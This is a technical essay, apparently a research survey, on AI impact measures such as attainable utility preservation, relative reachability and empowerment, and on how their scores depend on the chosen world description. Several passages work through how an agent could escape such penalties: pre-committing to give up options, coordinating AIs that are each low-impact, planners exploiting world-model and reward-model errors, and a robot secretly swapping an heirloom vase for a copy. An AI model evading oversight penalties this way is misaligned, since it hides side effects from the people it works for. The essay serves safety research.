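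An agent can lower a penalty on its future options by giving some of them up in advance, and building a subagent is only one way to do this. Even a perfect rule for recognising subagents would therefore not prevent it. For example, if the first robot can lock its own steering while it walks, it can pass right by the red button without becoming any more able to press it.

In the comments on the post, someone asked who is responsible if Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase, and said it depends on many things, including Carl's age. The commenter expected a robust measure to need similar detail about its surroundings. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction and that simple measures already worked in complex environments. That reply does not settle where the agent ends, which was the subject of the boulder example.

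Naiff and Goel point out that a measure that compares states of the world doesn't need to identify who caused a change. A broken vase counts the same whether the robot, its subagent or a person it has persuaded breaks it. But the designer must again choose which variables to compare, and the list may omit some that matter.

Armstrong and Levinstein use the boundary between agents to get a large effect from AIs that each have low impact by their own measures. Suppose an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate for aiming the laser and another the vertical one, and each cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. Each can give the right answer and still have low impact by its own measure, because the laser would miss without the other's coordinate. Together they deflect the asteroid. Several AIs might also cause a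 large impact this way by accident. The proposed fix is to make each AI indifferent to the others' outputs, which Armstrong and Levinstein describe as a patch for one particular problem.

### Plans that only seem close to the baseline

If an impact measure uses a learned encoder to describe the world, an agent could search for outcomes whose embeddings are closer to the baseline's than they should be. No published experiment seems to have tested this with an impact penalty, but robot planners run a very similar search. They look for actions whose predicted result has an embedding as close as possible to that of a goal image.

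Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, examined what happens as this search goes on. In each of 30 rounds, their main planner considers 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the smallest predicted distance to the goal, and uses those to generate the next round's sequences. They carried out the current plan after every round. In a task that requires going through a door between two rooms, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds and fell to 39% after 30, even though the predicted distance kept shrinking. Of the 122 problems solved by the plan from at least one round, the final plan failed on 64. Of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of their solved problems this way, and the other six lost at most 8%.

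This is drift, since the planner had no information about the model's errors. It kept the plans with the smallest predicted distance, and the longer it searched, the more those distances reflected the model's errors. In the task with the door, Tian and colleagues traced the errors to the training data, which recorded only half of the movement visible in the images. Correcting the data reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 5%. The model's own predictions were little help in telling failing plans from successful ones. The best measure based on them scored 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

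In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in planners that adjust their actions by following the model's gradients, but almost none in the sampling method that Tian and colleagues later used. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier comparison used a maze task, and the later experiments also found no lost problems on that task. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) reports that a planner that also adjusts the intermediate states can exploit the model's sensitivity to them. Its method blocks that part of the gradient.

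These errors were mostly in prediction. After the simulator carried out a failed plan, the encoder usually placed the result far from the goal. An impact penalty with the same fault would be too low when the robot chose its plan, but correct once the vase was broken. An error in the encoder itself would be worse, because the penalty would stay low even after the vase was broken. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) describes attacks of this kind on LeWorldModel, in which imperceptible changes to a goal image match its embedding to that of another scene and misdirect the planner. But the attacker edits the image directly, whereas a robot would have to produce the right image by moving real objects.

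Tian and colleagues propose a consistency check. A small network estimates the total movement needed to get from each predicted embedding to the next, and the check penalizes the planner if this estimate differs from the movement it planned. In the task with the door, this raised success from 39% to 76%. When they doubled the number of search rounds, success with the check fell to 65%, so a longer search seems to make the check less effective. The check also doesn't detect side effects. If the encoder omits the vase, a plan that breaks it can still produce consistent embeddings and pass.

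Agrawal and colleagues instead fine-tuned the world model on small disturbances chosen to make its errors as large as possible. Their planner then matched or beat the sampling method in a tenth of the time. This should help with errors that the training loss measures, but not when the embeddings leave out a vase.

Learned reward models deteriorate in a similar way. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 2023 experiments by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and optimised against a smaller one. The score the large model gave rose at first, then fell as optimisation continued.

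### Using many descriptions at once

A more general remedy is to score each plan under many different descriptions and use the highest score, so that a harmful plan has to escape all of them. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* gives a similar reason for using many auxiliary goals in AUP, which is that an action with large effects on many of them probably has a large effect on the true objective too. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a version based on a large set 𝒰 of utility functions. In simplified form, the penalty is

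R = max<sub>u ∈ 𝒰</sub> |E(u | X) − E(u | ¬X)|

where X means that the AI is on and ¬X that it is off. The set should contain roughly everything that people care about, plus a variety of other functions in case of weaknesses that nobody has thought of.

Taking the highest score also flags more harmless acts. Suppose each description gives a high score to half of all harmful plans and 5% of harmless acts, and that errors are independent across descriptions.

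| Number of descriptions | Harmful plans that escape them all | Harmless acts with at least one high score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 40% |
| 100 | almost none | 99% |

Averaging the scores would work much better here. If a high score counts as 1 and a low score as 0, harmful plans would average about 0.5 across 100 descriptions, and harmless acts about 0.05. But if only one description includes poisonous gas, releasing the gas might add just 0.01 to the average. Averaging therefore suits descriptions that are noisy versions of one another. A designer who wants protection from unforeseen harms needs descriptions that cover different things, and taking the maximum suits those better.

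Real descriptions also share mistakes. If all 100 rely on the same camera, none will register an invisible gas. Research on combining reward models has found the same limit. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* reports that cautious ways of combining several models can greatly reduce over-optimisation, and that it helps if the models differ in their original training as well as their fine-tuning, but some failures still appear in every model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining unbiased reward models reduces the problem, but notes that models fine-tuned from the same base may have correlated errors. Tian and colleagues tried penalising plans on which five versions of their world model disagreed. Success in the door task rose from 39% to 61%, a smaller gain than with the consistency check.

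*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent against every reward function that correlates well enough with the true one, instead of against a handful of examples. A designer could apply the same idea to an impact measure, but would have to estimate how closely each description tracks what people care about.

False alarms can also make evasion more attractive. Suppose there are now so many descriptions that replacing the heirloom with a convincing copy reduces the robot's reward by 2, to 8. The detour yields 9 if it scores zero, so the robot takes it. Now suppose one of the added descriptions wrongly raises the detour's score to 1, the same as openly breaking the vase. With μ at 3, the detour yields 6 and openly breaking the vase yields 7, so the robot makes the copy, which still yields 8.

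A designer might respond by lowering μ. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high μ and reducing it until the AI does something useful, but warn that a single step could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. No setting is safe in this example, because the robot secretly replaces the vase if μ is above 2 and breaks it openly if μ is below 2.

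## Whether a measure can be independent of representation

If a measure gave the same score under any description, designers would not have to choose variables, cells and goals. In 2018 Turner published a list of requirements for impact measures, including that a measure be "ontology-invariant". Turner reasoned that a description is only a way of viewing the world, so two people who do the same things with the same effects should calculate roughly the same impact, even if they represent what they perceive differently. *Towards a New Impact Measure* tried to meet every requirement on the list.

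In July 2020 Turner added a note withdrawing this way of grading measures. In an earlier comment, Turner suspected that people arguing over such requirements wanted impact measures for different purposes, and thought it better to ask which designs help us get an AI to do what we want. This leaves open whether any measure could have met the requirement. The answer depends on which changes of description must not affect the measure.

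### Three strengths of independence

A change of description may only rename the macrostates, keeping the same division of the world and the same predictions about which macrostate follows which. Relative reachability gives the same scores after such a change, and so does AUP if the designer translates its goals along with the labels. But counting changed features can give different scores even when only the labels change, as Miller's recoding of the vase, door and lamp showed.

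A stronger requirement is that the score should not change when a designer refines the representation, such as by splitting "vase in the room" into "green vase" and "blue vase". Refinement can raise total variation distance, and it can move relative reachability in either direction, as it did with the shards.

The strongest requirement covers every possible description. One of these puts all possible worlds in a single macrostate, so the actual outcome and the baseline are always the same state, and any measure that gives zero for no change gives zero for every act. Let I(a, D) be the impact of act a under description D, and let D<sub>0</sub> be the description with one macrostate. A measure that is independent of every description must satisfy

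I(a, D) = I(a, D<sub>0</sub>) = 0

for every act and every description. Krakovna made this point in a LessWrong comment in 2019.

A measure can be independent of representation only if it ignores outcomes altogether. Rohin Shah described such a measure in the comments on Turner's list of requirements. In his example, the task can earn at most 1, doing nothing earns 0, and every policy except doing nothing receives a penalty of 2. This penalty is the same under every description, but an agent that has it will never do anything. Shah conceded that the measure failed another of Turner's requirements, that impact should be a natural concept, and offered it as evidence that the list needed a requirement about usefulness.

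Independence under every refinement is just as demanding. Every description is a refinement of D<sub>0</sub>, because splitting the single macrostate often enough can produce any division of the world. A measure that no refinement could change would therefore also be zero for every act. The requirement is reasonable only if it is limited to refinements of a particular starting description, which the designer has to choose.

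A similar result holds for probability. Someone who knows nothing about the state of a vase might give each possibility an equal chance. The chance that the vase is whole is then 1/2 if the possibilities are "whole" and "broken", but 1/3 if they are "whole", "cracked" and "shattered". Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, prove that any method of inference that avoids such dependence and ignores irrelevant information is essentially logical entailment, so it supports almost no conclusions beyond those the evidence guarantees. They then show that independence under a restricted class of changes in representation can be a reasonable compromise. Their theorem does not cover impact measures, but Krakovna's argument uses a similar compromise.

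### The argument from reward-compatible descriptions

Krakovna's argument assumes that the impact measure is defined over macrostates. It also assumes a true human reward function r, which gives every microstate a number. Let D(x) be the macrostate that contains microstate x. A description is reward-compatible if it never merges two microstates with different rewards:

if r(x) ≠ r(y), then D(x) ≠ D(y).

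Krakovna calls a measure representation-invariant if it gives the same score under every reward-compatible description. This excludes D<sub>0</sub>, unless people are indifferent between all possible worlds.

The coarsest reward-compatible description, R, merges two microstates whenever their rewards are equal. Every other reward-compatible description refines R, so R can serve as the starting point required for independence under refinement.

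Suppose people care only about whether there is a vase in the room. R then has two macrostates, "vase" and "no vase", while a finer description distinguishes green vases from blue ones. If an AUP goal gives a reward of 1 for "vase", a designer can carry it over to the finer description by giving both colours a reward of 1. The robot can achieve the goal as well as before, so the penalty stays the same. But a random goal defined on the finer description might reward only green vases, and no goal on R corresponds to that.

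Relative reachability normally counts single macrostates, so the split adds one to the count. Krakovna therefore modifies it to allow counting sets of macrostates, so that "reach a vase" becomes "reach a green vase or a blue one". By this argument, both measures are representation-invariant if and only if they are defined over R.

As a numerical check, suppose the robot can repaint the vase in either colour and can break it, but can't bring in another vase. The table shows the impact of breaking the vase, calculated without discounting.

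| Measure | Vase or no vase | Green vase, blue vase or no vase |
|---|---|---|
| AUP, single goal "vase in the room" | 1 | 1 |
| AUP, average over random goals | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Relative reachability, single macrostates | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Relative reachability, only the sets "vase" and "no vase" | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Relative reachability, every non-empty set of macrostates | 0.33 | 0.43 |

The goal and the two sets carried over from R keep their scores, as Krakovna argued. The scores for the random goals change because the designer drew new goals for the finer description.

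### Conditions that the argument needs

The last row of the table shows that using sets isn't enough. With two macrostates, breaking the vase puts one of the three non-empty sets out of reach. With three macrostates, it puts three of the seven out of reach. To keep the score at 0.33, the designer has to leave out the sets that exist only in the finer description, such as "green vase". Krakovna's comment does not mention this restriction.

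Leaving them out also changes the score for harmless acts. If the robot spills a dye that turns the vase permanently blue, the score on R is zero, because nobody cares about the colour. On the finer description, counting every set gives 1/7, or about 0.14, because a green vase is now out of reach. So the measure keeps its score under refinement because the designer excludes whatever the refinement adds. The argument is still useful, since R determines which additions are safe to ignore.

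R also groups microstates only by their present reward, and two microstates with the same reward can have different futures. Suppose people care only about whether a vase is whole, and the robot moves it from the middle of a shelf to the edge, where it has a 50% chance of falling before anyone can move it back. The vase is still whole, so under R the room is in the same macrostate as the baseline, and AUP gives a score of 0. On a finer description that includes the vase's position, the robot's best chance of having a whole vase at the end of the day has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the score is 0.5. Both descriptions are reward-compatible and use the same goal.

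It must therefore also be possible to predict the next macrostate from the current one, which is the extra condition in bisimulation. A designer could split R until this holds, for example by dividing "whole" into "whole, in the middle" and "whole, at the edge". But in a real room, whether the vase falls may depend on a draught, which depends on how the air is moving. Meeting the condition exactly could require a description almost as detailed as the microstate, so a practical version would have to accept approximate predictions.

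It is probably better to use R only to define the goals and let the agent predict with its most accurate model. Moving the vase to the edge then scores 0.5 no matter how the designer describes the goal. But the score still depends on the agent's world model, because a model that ignored draughts might predict that the vase would stay on the shelf.

The agent's sensors can also prevent the argument from applying. If the camera can't distinguish poisonous gas from ordinary air, no description based on single images is reward-compatible.

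R also contains information about people's values. It has one macrostate for each level of reward, so a designer who had it could tell whether people value any two worlds equally, and would lack only the order of the levels and the sizes of the gaps between them. R also merges worlds that differ a great deal. If the robot breaks a vase worth 5 to its owner and also does a repair worth 5, the total reward is unchanged and the room stays in the same macrostate. A designer who wanted to keep the vase and the repair separate could start from a richer description that does so. The measure would then be independent under refinements of that description, but not under every reward-compatible description.

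### A bucket of water beside a pool

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot that has to cross a shallow pool. A bucket of water with a slightly different balance of salts from the pool water stands in front of the pool. The robot's fastest route is to run through the pool, kicking the bucket in as it goes.

Whether the robot can undo the spill depends on how the water is described. If only the amount matters, the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. Restoring the exact balance of salts would take a lot of work, and recovering the original molecules would be impossible. Any of these could be the right standard. The water might be ordinary, someone might have balanced its salts for an industrial process, or it might be from the last bath somebody's husband took before he died.

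In the comments, Turner argued that the robot would walk round the bucket anyway, and that there was no real risk in doing so, since kicking it would affect most goals. Armstrong replied that the robot should sometimes kick it. An agent that avoids every act that could do large, irreversible damage according to some utility function can't do anything.

Krakovna thought that the talk of molecules and reversibility distracted from the main objection, and restated that objection using the earlier argument. AUP can distinguish precious water from ordinary water if it uses a reward-compatible description. But a value-agnostic measure has no access to the true reward function, so nothing guarantees that its description is reward-compatible. The measure could therefore give the same penalty for kicking either bucket. Armstrong called this an excellent summary, and Turner called it very cogent.

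Suppose two worlds contain the same pool, bucket and robot and obey the same physical laws. In the first, nobody cares which water is in the bucket. In the second, a widow would lose something worth 10 if the robot kicked the bucket. Kicking it saves the robot time worth 1 in either world. A value-agnostic measure has the same inputs in both worlds, so it gives kicking the bucket the same score, p. If the weighted penalty μp is less than 1, the robot kicks the bucket in both worlds, and the widow loses the water. If μp is more than 1, the robot walks around the bucket in both worlds and wastes time in the first. No setting of μ and no value-agnostic choice of description gives the right behaviour in both.

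The widow's attachment to the water is presumably recorded in her brain, so the worlds would not be physically identical. But the measure could use that difference only by treating the state of her brain as evidence of what matters to her, and it would then no longer be value-agnostic.

Krakovna's claim about guarantees needs a small correction. If reward depends only on microstates, the complete physical description is always reward-compatible, and a designer can choose it without knowing anything about human values. That description distinguishes the widow's water from every other bucketful, but it also distinguishes all other physically different states, so nearly every act appears to have a large impact. A value-agnostic designer can't guarantee a description that is both reward-compatible and coarse enough for the agent to do anything useful.

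Choosing to be cautious also requires some knowledge of values. Suppose one bucket in a thousand is as precious as the widow's. If the robot kicks every bucket, the average loss to people is 0.01 per bucket and the time saved is worth 1, so always walking round would be much worse overall. If half of all buckets were precious, the average loss would be 5 and walking round would be right, even though the physics is the same.

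Two commenters looked for a way to avoid relying on human preferences. Michael Cohen proposed looking at the cost of replacing what the robot destroys. For most goals, a new bucket of water with the same balance of salts is as good as the old one, even though its atoms are different. If the mixture is expensive to make, kicking it away sets back every goal that requires it by roughly the cost of replacing it. AUP might therefore protect the industrial water more than the ordinary water, though Cohen was very unsure whether AUP would work this way.

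Donald Hobson imagined a bucket of water meant for a nuclear reactor that will explode if the water's salts are slightly wrong. A bucket with the right salts and one with the wrong salts may look alike now, but the later explosion is a large physical difference, and a measure could detect it from the amount of energy involved, without any human judgment.

Both suggestions help with the industrial bucket, where the difference in value comes with a difference in cost or physical consequences. They don't help with the widow's bathwater, which is cheap to replace and can be replaced without causing an explosion. Armstrong told Hobson that what counts as the same macrostate varies with what people want. If someone just needs a liquid, even purple-tinted alcohol would do as a replacement, but for the widow any change is irreversible.

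Krakovna suggested two ways to supply the missing information. If the robot is crossing the pool to put out a fire, the designer can lower μ so that the robot is free to kick the bucket. The designer can also account for the value of the water through the weights on states or goals. Krakovna added that people might not have to supply those weights, because an AI could infer preferences from the state the world is already in. For example, if someone has kept a bucket of old bathwater under a lid for years, it probably matters to them. Armstrong agreed that an impact measure needs some information about human preferences, but not all of it, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact.

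### Turner's reply about power

Turner's main response to the bucket example was that it poses the wrong problem. Looking at the world and working out what it means for people to be minimally affected is hard, and Turner said that AUP does not attempt it. AUP aims to stop an agent from taking away people's power, so that they can still get the agent to do what they want. If a robot kicks the widow's bucket, its owners can correct it before it reaches the next one, as long as it hasn't gained the power to resist them.

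Turner later based this on his catastrophic convergence conjecture, which holds that badly specified goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give an agent a reason to seek power. If the conjecture is right, penalizing an agent for gaining power would protect people's ability to get what they want, even if the penalty used no information about those people or their goals.

This reply grants that the widow may lose the water but holds that an impact measure has a more important job, so it doesn't rebut the argument about the two worlds. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of pessimism about impact measures pointed out that if a measure prevents only catastrophes, an AI that depends on it for safety isn't safe for ordinary tasks such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve the AI for work important enough to justify lesser side effects, such as reducing the risk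 of human extinction.

The reply doesn't make the measure independent of representation either, because in a description with only one macrostate, no agent could have more power than another. Turner's 2019 condition says that an ontology must be able to represent what we care about. This rules out the one-macrostate description, and is close to requiring a reward-compatible ontology.

With random goals, a large gain in power may not score high under every sensible description, so AUP may not meet even Turner's 2018 requirement that impact be *roughly* the same. Suppose a robot can reach 2 of a world's 20 states. A takeover would let it reach all 20, while a minor accident would leave it with only 1. With the same kind of random goals as in the example with the shards, AUP's average penalty is 0.29 for the takeover and 0.17 for the accident. If every state is split into 100 that the robot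 can choose among, the takeover increases its options from 200 to 2,000, for a penalty of 0.0045, while the accident reduces them to 100, for a larger penalty of 0.0049.

The value of extra options levels off because a robot that can already choose among 200 states will almost always find one with a reward close to the maximum. It would not level off so soon for goals that keep benefiting from more resources, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Turner's reply is therefore much stronger for such goals, but it requires someone to choose them.

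The same disagreement came up when Turner described impact as a change in our ability to get what we want. Issa Rice objected that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and of the concepts people use before it could calculate this. Rice argued that an AI without that understanding would either do nothing or make many mistakes, and could not see what the theory would add to safety if the AI had it. Barnett answered that maximising a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous, but using slightly wrong goals to measure impact might still produce a reasonable penalty. Turner agreed, and added that the theory only describes why people find things impactful, while the design Turner favoured would not need to learn human values.

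Barnett's answer is plausible where the wrong goals overlap with the right ones. For example, a goal about ceramic ornaments will probably protect a vase. The answer is less plausible in the widow's case, because hardly any goal a designer would think of depends on which bathwater is in a bucket.

### Safety, usefulness and value-agnosticism

Turner's 2018 list also required a measure to be value-agnostic, because impact measures are most useful as a backup in case an AI learns the wrong values. If the measure relies on those same values, it can fail when the value learning does. Suppose each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 1% of the time, but if the measure fails whenever the value learning does, both fail together 10% of the time.

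In the comments, Shah proposed also requiring that the measure by itself rule out every scenario in which humanity goes extinct, while still allowing an AI to do most of what people use AI for today. Shah doubted that any measure could do this while remaining agnostic about values, goals, representations and environments. Shah gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. People could have valued human superiority at games so highly that AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure with no information about values would give AlphaGo the same result in that society as in ours.

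Turner answered that a low-impact agent could beat us at Go and still leave us able to beat it, for example by switching it off. Losing a game doesn't destroy our ability to achieve our goals, as a real catastrophe would. Turner thought human goals aren't like those of hypothetical people who wish only to remain undefeated forever.

The LessWrong contributor Wei Dai offered a goal that does have this form, which is never to cause an instance of extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner acknowledged that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations, and called this a separate problem. Turner also doubted that people hold the goal so absolutely, because extreme suffering has already happened and we don't regard everything since as ruined. Dai replied that a superintelligent AI could cause far more extreme suffering than anything in history, and that people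 might want to avoid being responsible for it. Dai's example is harder to dismiss than the one about Go, because being able to switch the AI off afterwards protects only future victims.

Shah summed up the doubt by saying that "impact" either depends on human values, fails to prevent some catastrophe, or stops the AI from doing anything useful. In 2019 Shah described the same problem as a conflict between objectivity, safety and usefulness, and observed that researchers working on impact measures usually said little about usefulness. Turner wondered whether the criticism was falsifiable, and asked for an example of a terrible scenario with a low objective impact, which Turner had yet to see.

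Paul Christiano questioned whether catastrophes and useful work differ in objective impact. He expected the default bad outcome to be gradual, with increasingly powerful AI making the world change faster and become more complicated until people relied on AI for everything and could no longer choose where they were going. But an AI that helped people through such a period, by negotiating agreements or improving institutions, would also change the world a great deal, so a limit on total change could not easily prevent the bad outcome without also blocking the help. Turner replied that limiting how far each agent can push the world would at least slow the change, and might make it possible to build safe question-answering systems that could help with the remaining problems.

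The two worlds with the bucket prove only part of Shah's claim. They show that a value-agnostic measure must sometimes be wrong, but the result is only that one person loses something precious or a robot wastes a little time. Shah claims that some of the mistakes will be catastrophic or will make the AI useless. That remains a conjecture, though Christiano's scenario makes it more plausible. Turner later said that Shah's three requirements were about right.

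In the 2021 interview on AXRP, Krakovna credited Shah with the point about value-agnostic measures. She also tentatively suggested keeping a separate impact measure even if it has to be learned from human preferences, because a reward function with an explicit part for low impact might be easier for people to interpret than one that mixed everything together.

A measure based on R would also keep some of the protection that Turner wanted from a backup. R records which differences matter to people but not which outcomes they prefer, so it is the same for someone who likes vases whole and someone who likes them broken. Suppose an AI wrongly learns that people prefer broken vases. Its reward will encourage it to break them, but a description built from the same mistaken values will still distinguish whole vases from broken ones, so the penalty can still count the damage. If the AI never learns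 that anyone cares about vases, both the reward and the penalty will leave vases out.

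## Attempts to derive the right description from the environment

If every useful impact measure depends on how the environment is described, the environment itself might still favour a description that includes vases and leaves out air molecules. Four lines of research suggest ways to find one, by measuring an agent's influence over its own sensors, the time it takes to get from one state to another, the variables that different models must share, or the similarities between separately trained networks. For each, we can ask whether it registers the vase but ignores the air, whether it gives the same score when a designer splits states, and what the designer still has to choose.

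### Empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choice of actions can influence what its sensors later register. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed it as a fairly universal alternative to utility functions that designers write case by case. If A is a sequence of actions and Y is the sensor reading afterwards, the agent's empowerment in state s is

𝔈(s) = max<sub>p(A)</sub> I(A; Y | s), where I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

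H(Y) is the uncertainty about the reading, in bits, when the actions are unknown, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once they are known. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, stresses that an agent seeking empowerment does not itself choose actions from the maximizing distribution. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can bring about.

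Using empowerment as an impact measure is an inference, since Klyubin and colleagues did not propose it for that purpose. The simplest version would penalise any change in the robot's empowerment relative to the baseline. In the room with a vase and a lamp, the robot can bring about four states, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. After breaking the vase, it can bring about only two, so it has lost 1 bit.

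The formula uses only probabilities, so a one-to-one recoding such as Miller's doesn't change the score. Adding unpredictable air to the description doesn't change it either. If the sensors also record which of 100 equally likely patterns the air is in, and the robot can't influence the pattern, H(Y) and H(Y | A) both rise by 6.6 bits and their difference stays the same. AUP's average over random goals, by contrast, shrank.

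The logarithm also keeps changes in empowerment the same when every state splits into the same number of new ones. In the earlier example, a takeover raised a robot's options from 2 states to 20, and an accident cut them from 2 to 1. Splitting every state into 100 made the accident score worse than the takeover under AUP. Empowerment changes by 3.3 bits for the takeover and 1 bit for the accident, both before and after the split.

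Uneven splits are still a problem. If the description distinguishes nine arrangements of the shards, the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.15 bits for the robot that can move the shards and 3.3 bits for the robot that can't. The penalty for jamming the lamp is 1 bit in every case, so the two robots again rank the acts in opposite orders.

The choice of sensors matters at least as much. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion to the original proposal, notes that an agent's actuators contribute to empowerment only if they affect its sensors through the environment. A robot that can release a gas gains no empowerment from that ability if nothing it senses depends on the gas. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice explicit with a matrix that selects which parts of the state count. It also adds sensor noise, which keeps the channel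 capacity finite when the readings are continuous.

The score then depends on the amount of noise. For a simple channel with random noise, the capacity is ½ log<sub>2</sub>(1 + P/N), where P is the variance the agent can produce in the signal and N is the variance of the noise. If P/N is 100 for a dimmable lamp, jamming its dimmer removes 3.3 bits of capacity. With a light meter ten times as precise, P/N is 10,000 and jamming the dimmer removes 6.6 bits. Breaking the vase removes 1 bit with either meter.

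The designer also has to choose how far ahead to look. If the robot can wait, switch the lamp or break the vase at each step, it loses 0.58 bits by breaking the vase with a horizon of one step and 1 bit with two or more. These figures are based only on the final reading. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version based on the whole sequence of states, so breaking the vase at different times counts as different outcomes. The loss from having already broken it then rises to 2.6 bits with a horizon of ten steps.

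### Measures of human power

Empowerment as used so far concerns the robot's control, but the vase's owner presumably cares more about their own. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, estimate how many goals a person can attain. They treat a goal as a set of states and define the person's power in bits as

W(s) = log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>g</sub> V<sub>g</sub>(s)<sup>ζ</sup>

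Here V<sub>g</sub> is the probability that the person attains goal g when pursuing it. The exponent ζ, which they suggest setting to 2, gives extra weight to goals the person can attain reliably. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has 2 bits.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, intend the robot to increase long-term human power, not merely to leave it alone. In a small grid world where every open square was a possible goal, a robot trained this way fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs. The result supports the measure as an objective, but the grid already fixed how the world was divided into states. They also mention forbidding the robot to let long-term human power fall below its starting level, which is closer to an impact penalty, but warn that this constraint may be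 impossible to satisfy.

Goals are sets of states, so a designer can carry the goal "the vase is whole" over to a finer description, as in the argument about reward-compatible descriptions. The 2025 paper considers making each final state a separate goal, but objects that these goals "would not behave well under world model refinements".

The room with the vase and lamp illustrates the objection. Suppose the owner can switch the lamp and smash the vase, but can't control which of nine equally likely arrangements the shards fall into. With the four original goals, the owner loses 1 bit by breaking the vase. If every state is a goal, each of the 18 combinations of shards and lamp has a probability of 1/9 and adds 1/81 to the sum. The owner then starts with log<sub>2</sub>(2 + 18/81), or 1.15 bits, and has 1 bit after the vase breaks, a loss of only 0.15 bits.

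The 2026 paper derives a similar formula from axioms, one of which treats all goals alike. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals can distort the result, for example because some goals come in many more variations than others. They suggest instead making every state a goal. This removes the separate list, but the score then depends on how the world model divides up states, which was the objection raised in the earlier paper. They considered adding axioms about refining the model but decided against it because the notation would be complicated.

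The model of human error also makes measured power depend on how the designer lists the options. When k options each lead to a different goal, the person chooses the intended one with probability e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + k − 1), where β measures how rational the person is. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, six options give 1.1 bits of power and sixty give −0.4. A person with six options therefore appears to lose power if the designer lists ten trivial variants of each, although nothing in the room has changed.

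The designer must also decide whose power counts. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses how an assistant that increases its user's empowerment can reduce a bystander's. Heitzig and Potham add up power across people in a way that favours those who have least, but the designer must still choose which people to include.

### Distances learned from dynamics

Another approach measures the distance from one state to another by the time it takes to get there. If N is the number of steps from x to y, the shortest expected time is

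T(x, y) = min<sub>π</sub> E[N]

where π is again a rule for choosing actions. Reinforcement-learning researchers usually train networks to estimate such times to help agents plan or explore, so using them to measure impact is mostly an inference. Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues did propose for impact, is based on a discounted chance of arrival instead. The 2026 version of Heitzig and Potham's measure uses the same kind of discounted chance for a person's goals, and they call it a hybrid of reachability and attainable utility.

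An impact measure could use T(s, b), the time needed to return from the actual state s to the baseline b. This gives all changes a common unit, which the list with air pressure and share prices lacked. If switching the lamp back on takes one step and fetching a replacement vase takes 50, the scores are 1 and 50. The direction matters because a vase that takes one step to break may be impossible to mend.

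The air makes returning to the exact original state take much longer. With 100 equally likely air patterns at every step, the robot waits an average of 100 steps for the original pattern if it has only walked past the vase or has also turned off the lamp, and 149 if it has broken the vase. The extra 49 steps are noticeable here, but they would be negligible compared with the time 10<sup>27</sup> molecules would need to return to their original positions. Real experience used to train a network would never include such a return.

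The designer therefore has to group states first, and the times depend on the grouping. If "whole vase" includes replicas, breaking the heirloom scores 50. If the description separates the heirloom from its replicas, the robot can never get back, and the score is infinite. For a robot with fixed sensors and abilities, splitting the target state can only lengthen the return, so this score behaves more predictably than relative reachability, but it is not independent of the split. (Bisimulation, which groups states by how they behave, can't supply the grouping by itself, because without a reward function it puts every state in one group.)

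The times also depend on whose behaviour the network learned from. Suppose a robot locks a safe whose code is 123. Someone who knows the code can undo this in three steps, but someone pressing digits at random needs 1,000 on average. Moving a chair ten squares along a corridor takes 10 steps to undo with the best policy, but an average of 100 if the chair starts at a closed end and moves one square forwards or backwards at random each step. Moving the chair therefore counts as the larger impact if the network learned from the best policy, but as the smaller one if it learned from random behaviour.

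Even with a sensible grouping and policy, the measure reflects the effort needed to undo a change. Disturbing a shelf of books whose order nobody cares about scores twenty times as much as breaking the replaceable vase if the robot would need 1,000 steps to put the books back in order.

The environment's dynamics may be more useful for finding the grouping than for measuring distances within it. Over an hour, the air mixes thoroughly, while an undisturbed vase stays the same. A designer could keep the parts of the state that last and discard the parts that mix, but would have to choose a time period, because the air pattern also lasts over a few milliseconds.

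### Natural latents

John Wentworth has long argued that many different minds in the same environment would arrive at the same concepts, which he calls natural abstractions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under precise conditions, one mind's concept must be recoverable from another's. The paper does not discuss impact measures, so applying its result to them is an inference.

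A latent variable is something a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two observations, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>. A latent Λ is natural if it satisfies

mediation: P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X<sub>1</sub>) = 0 and H(Λ | X<sub>2</sub>) = 0

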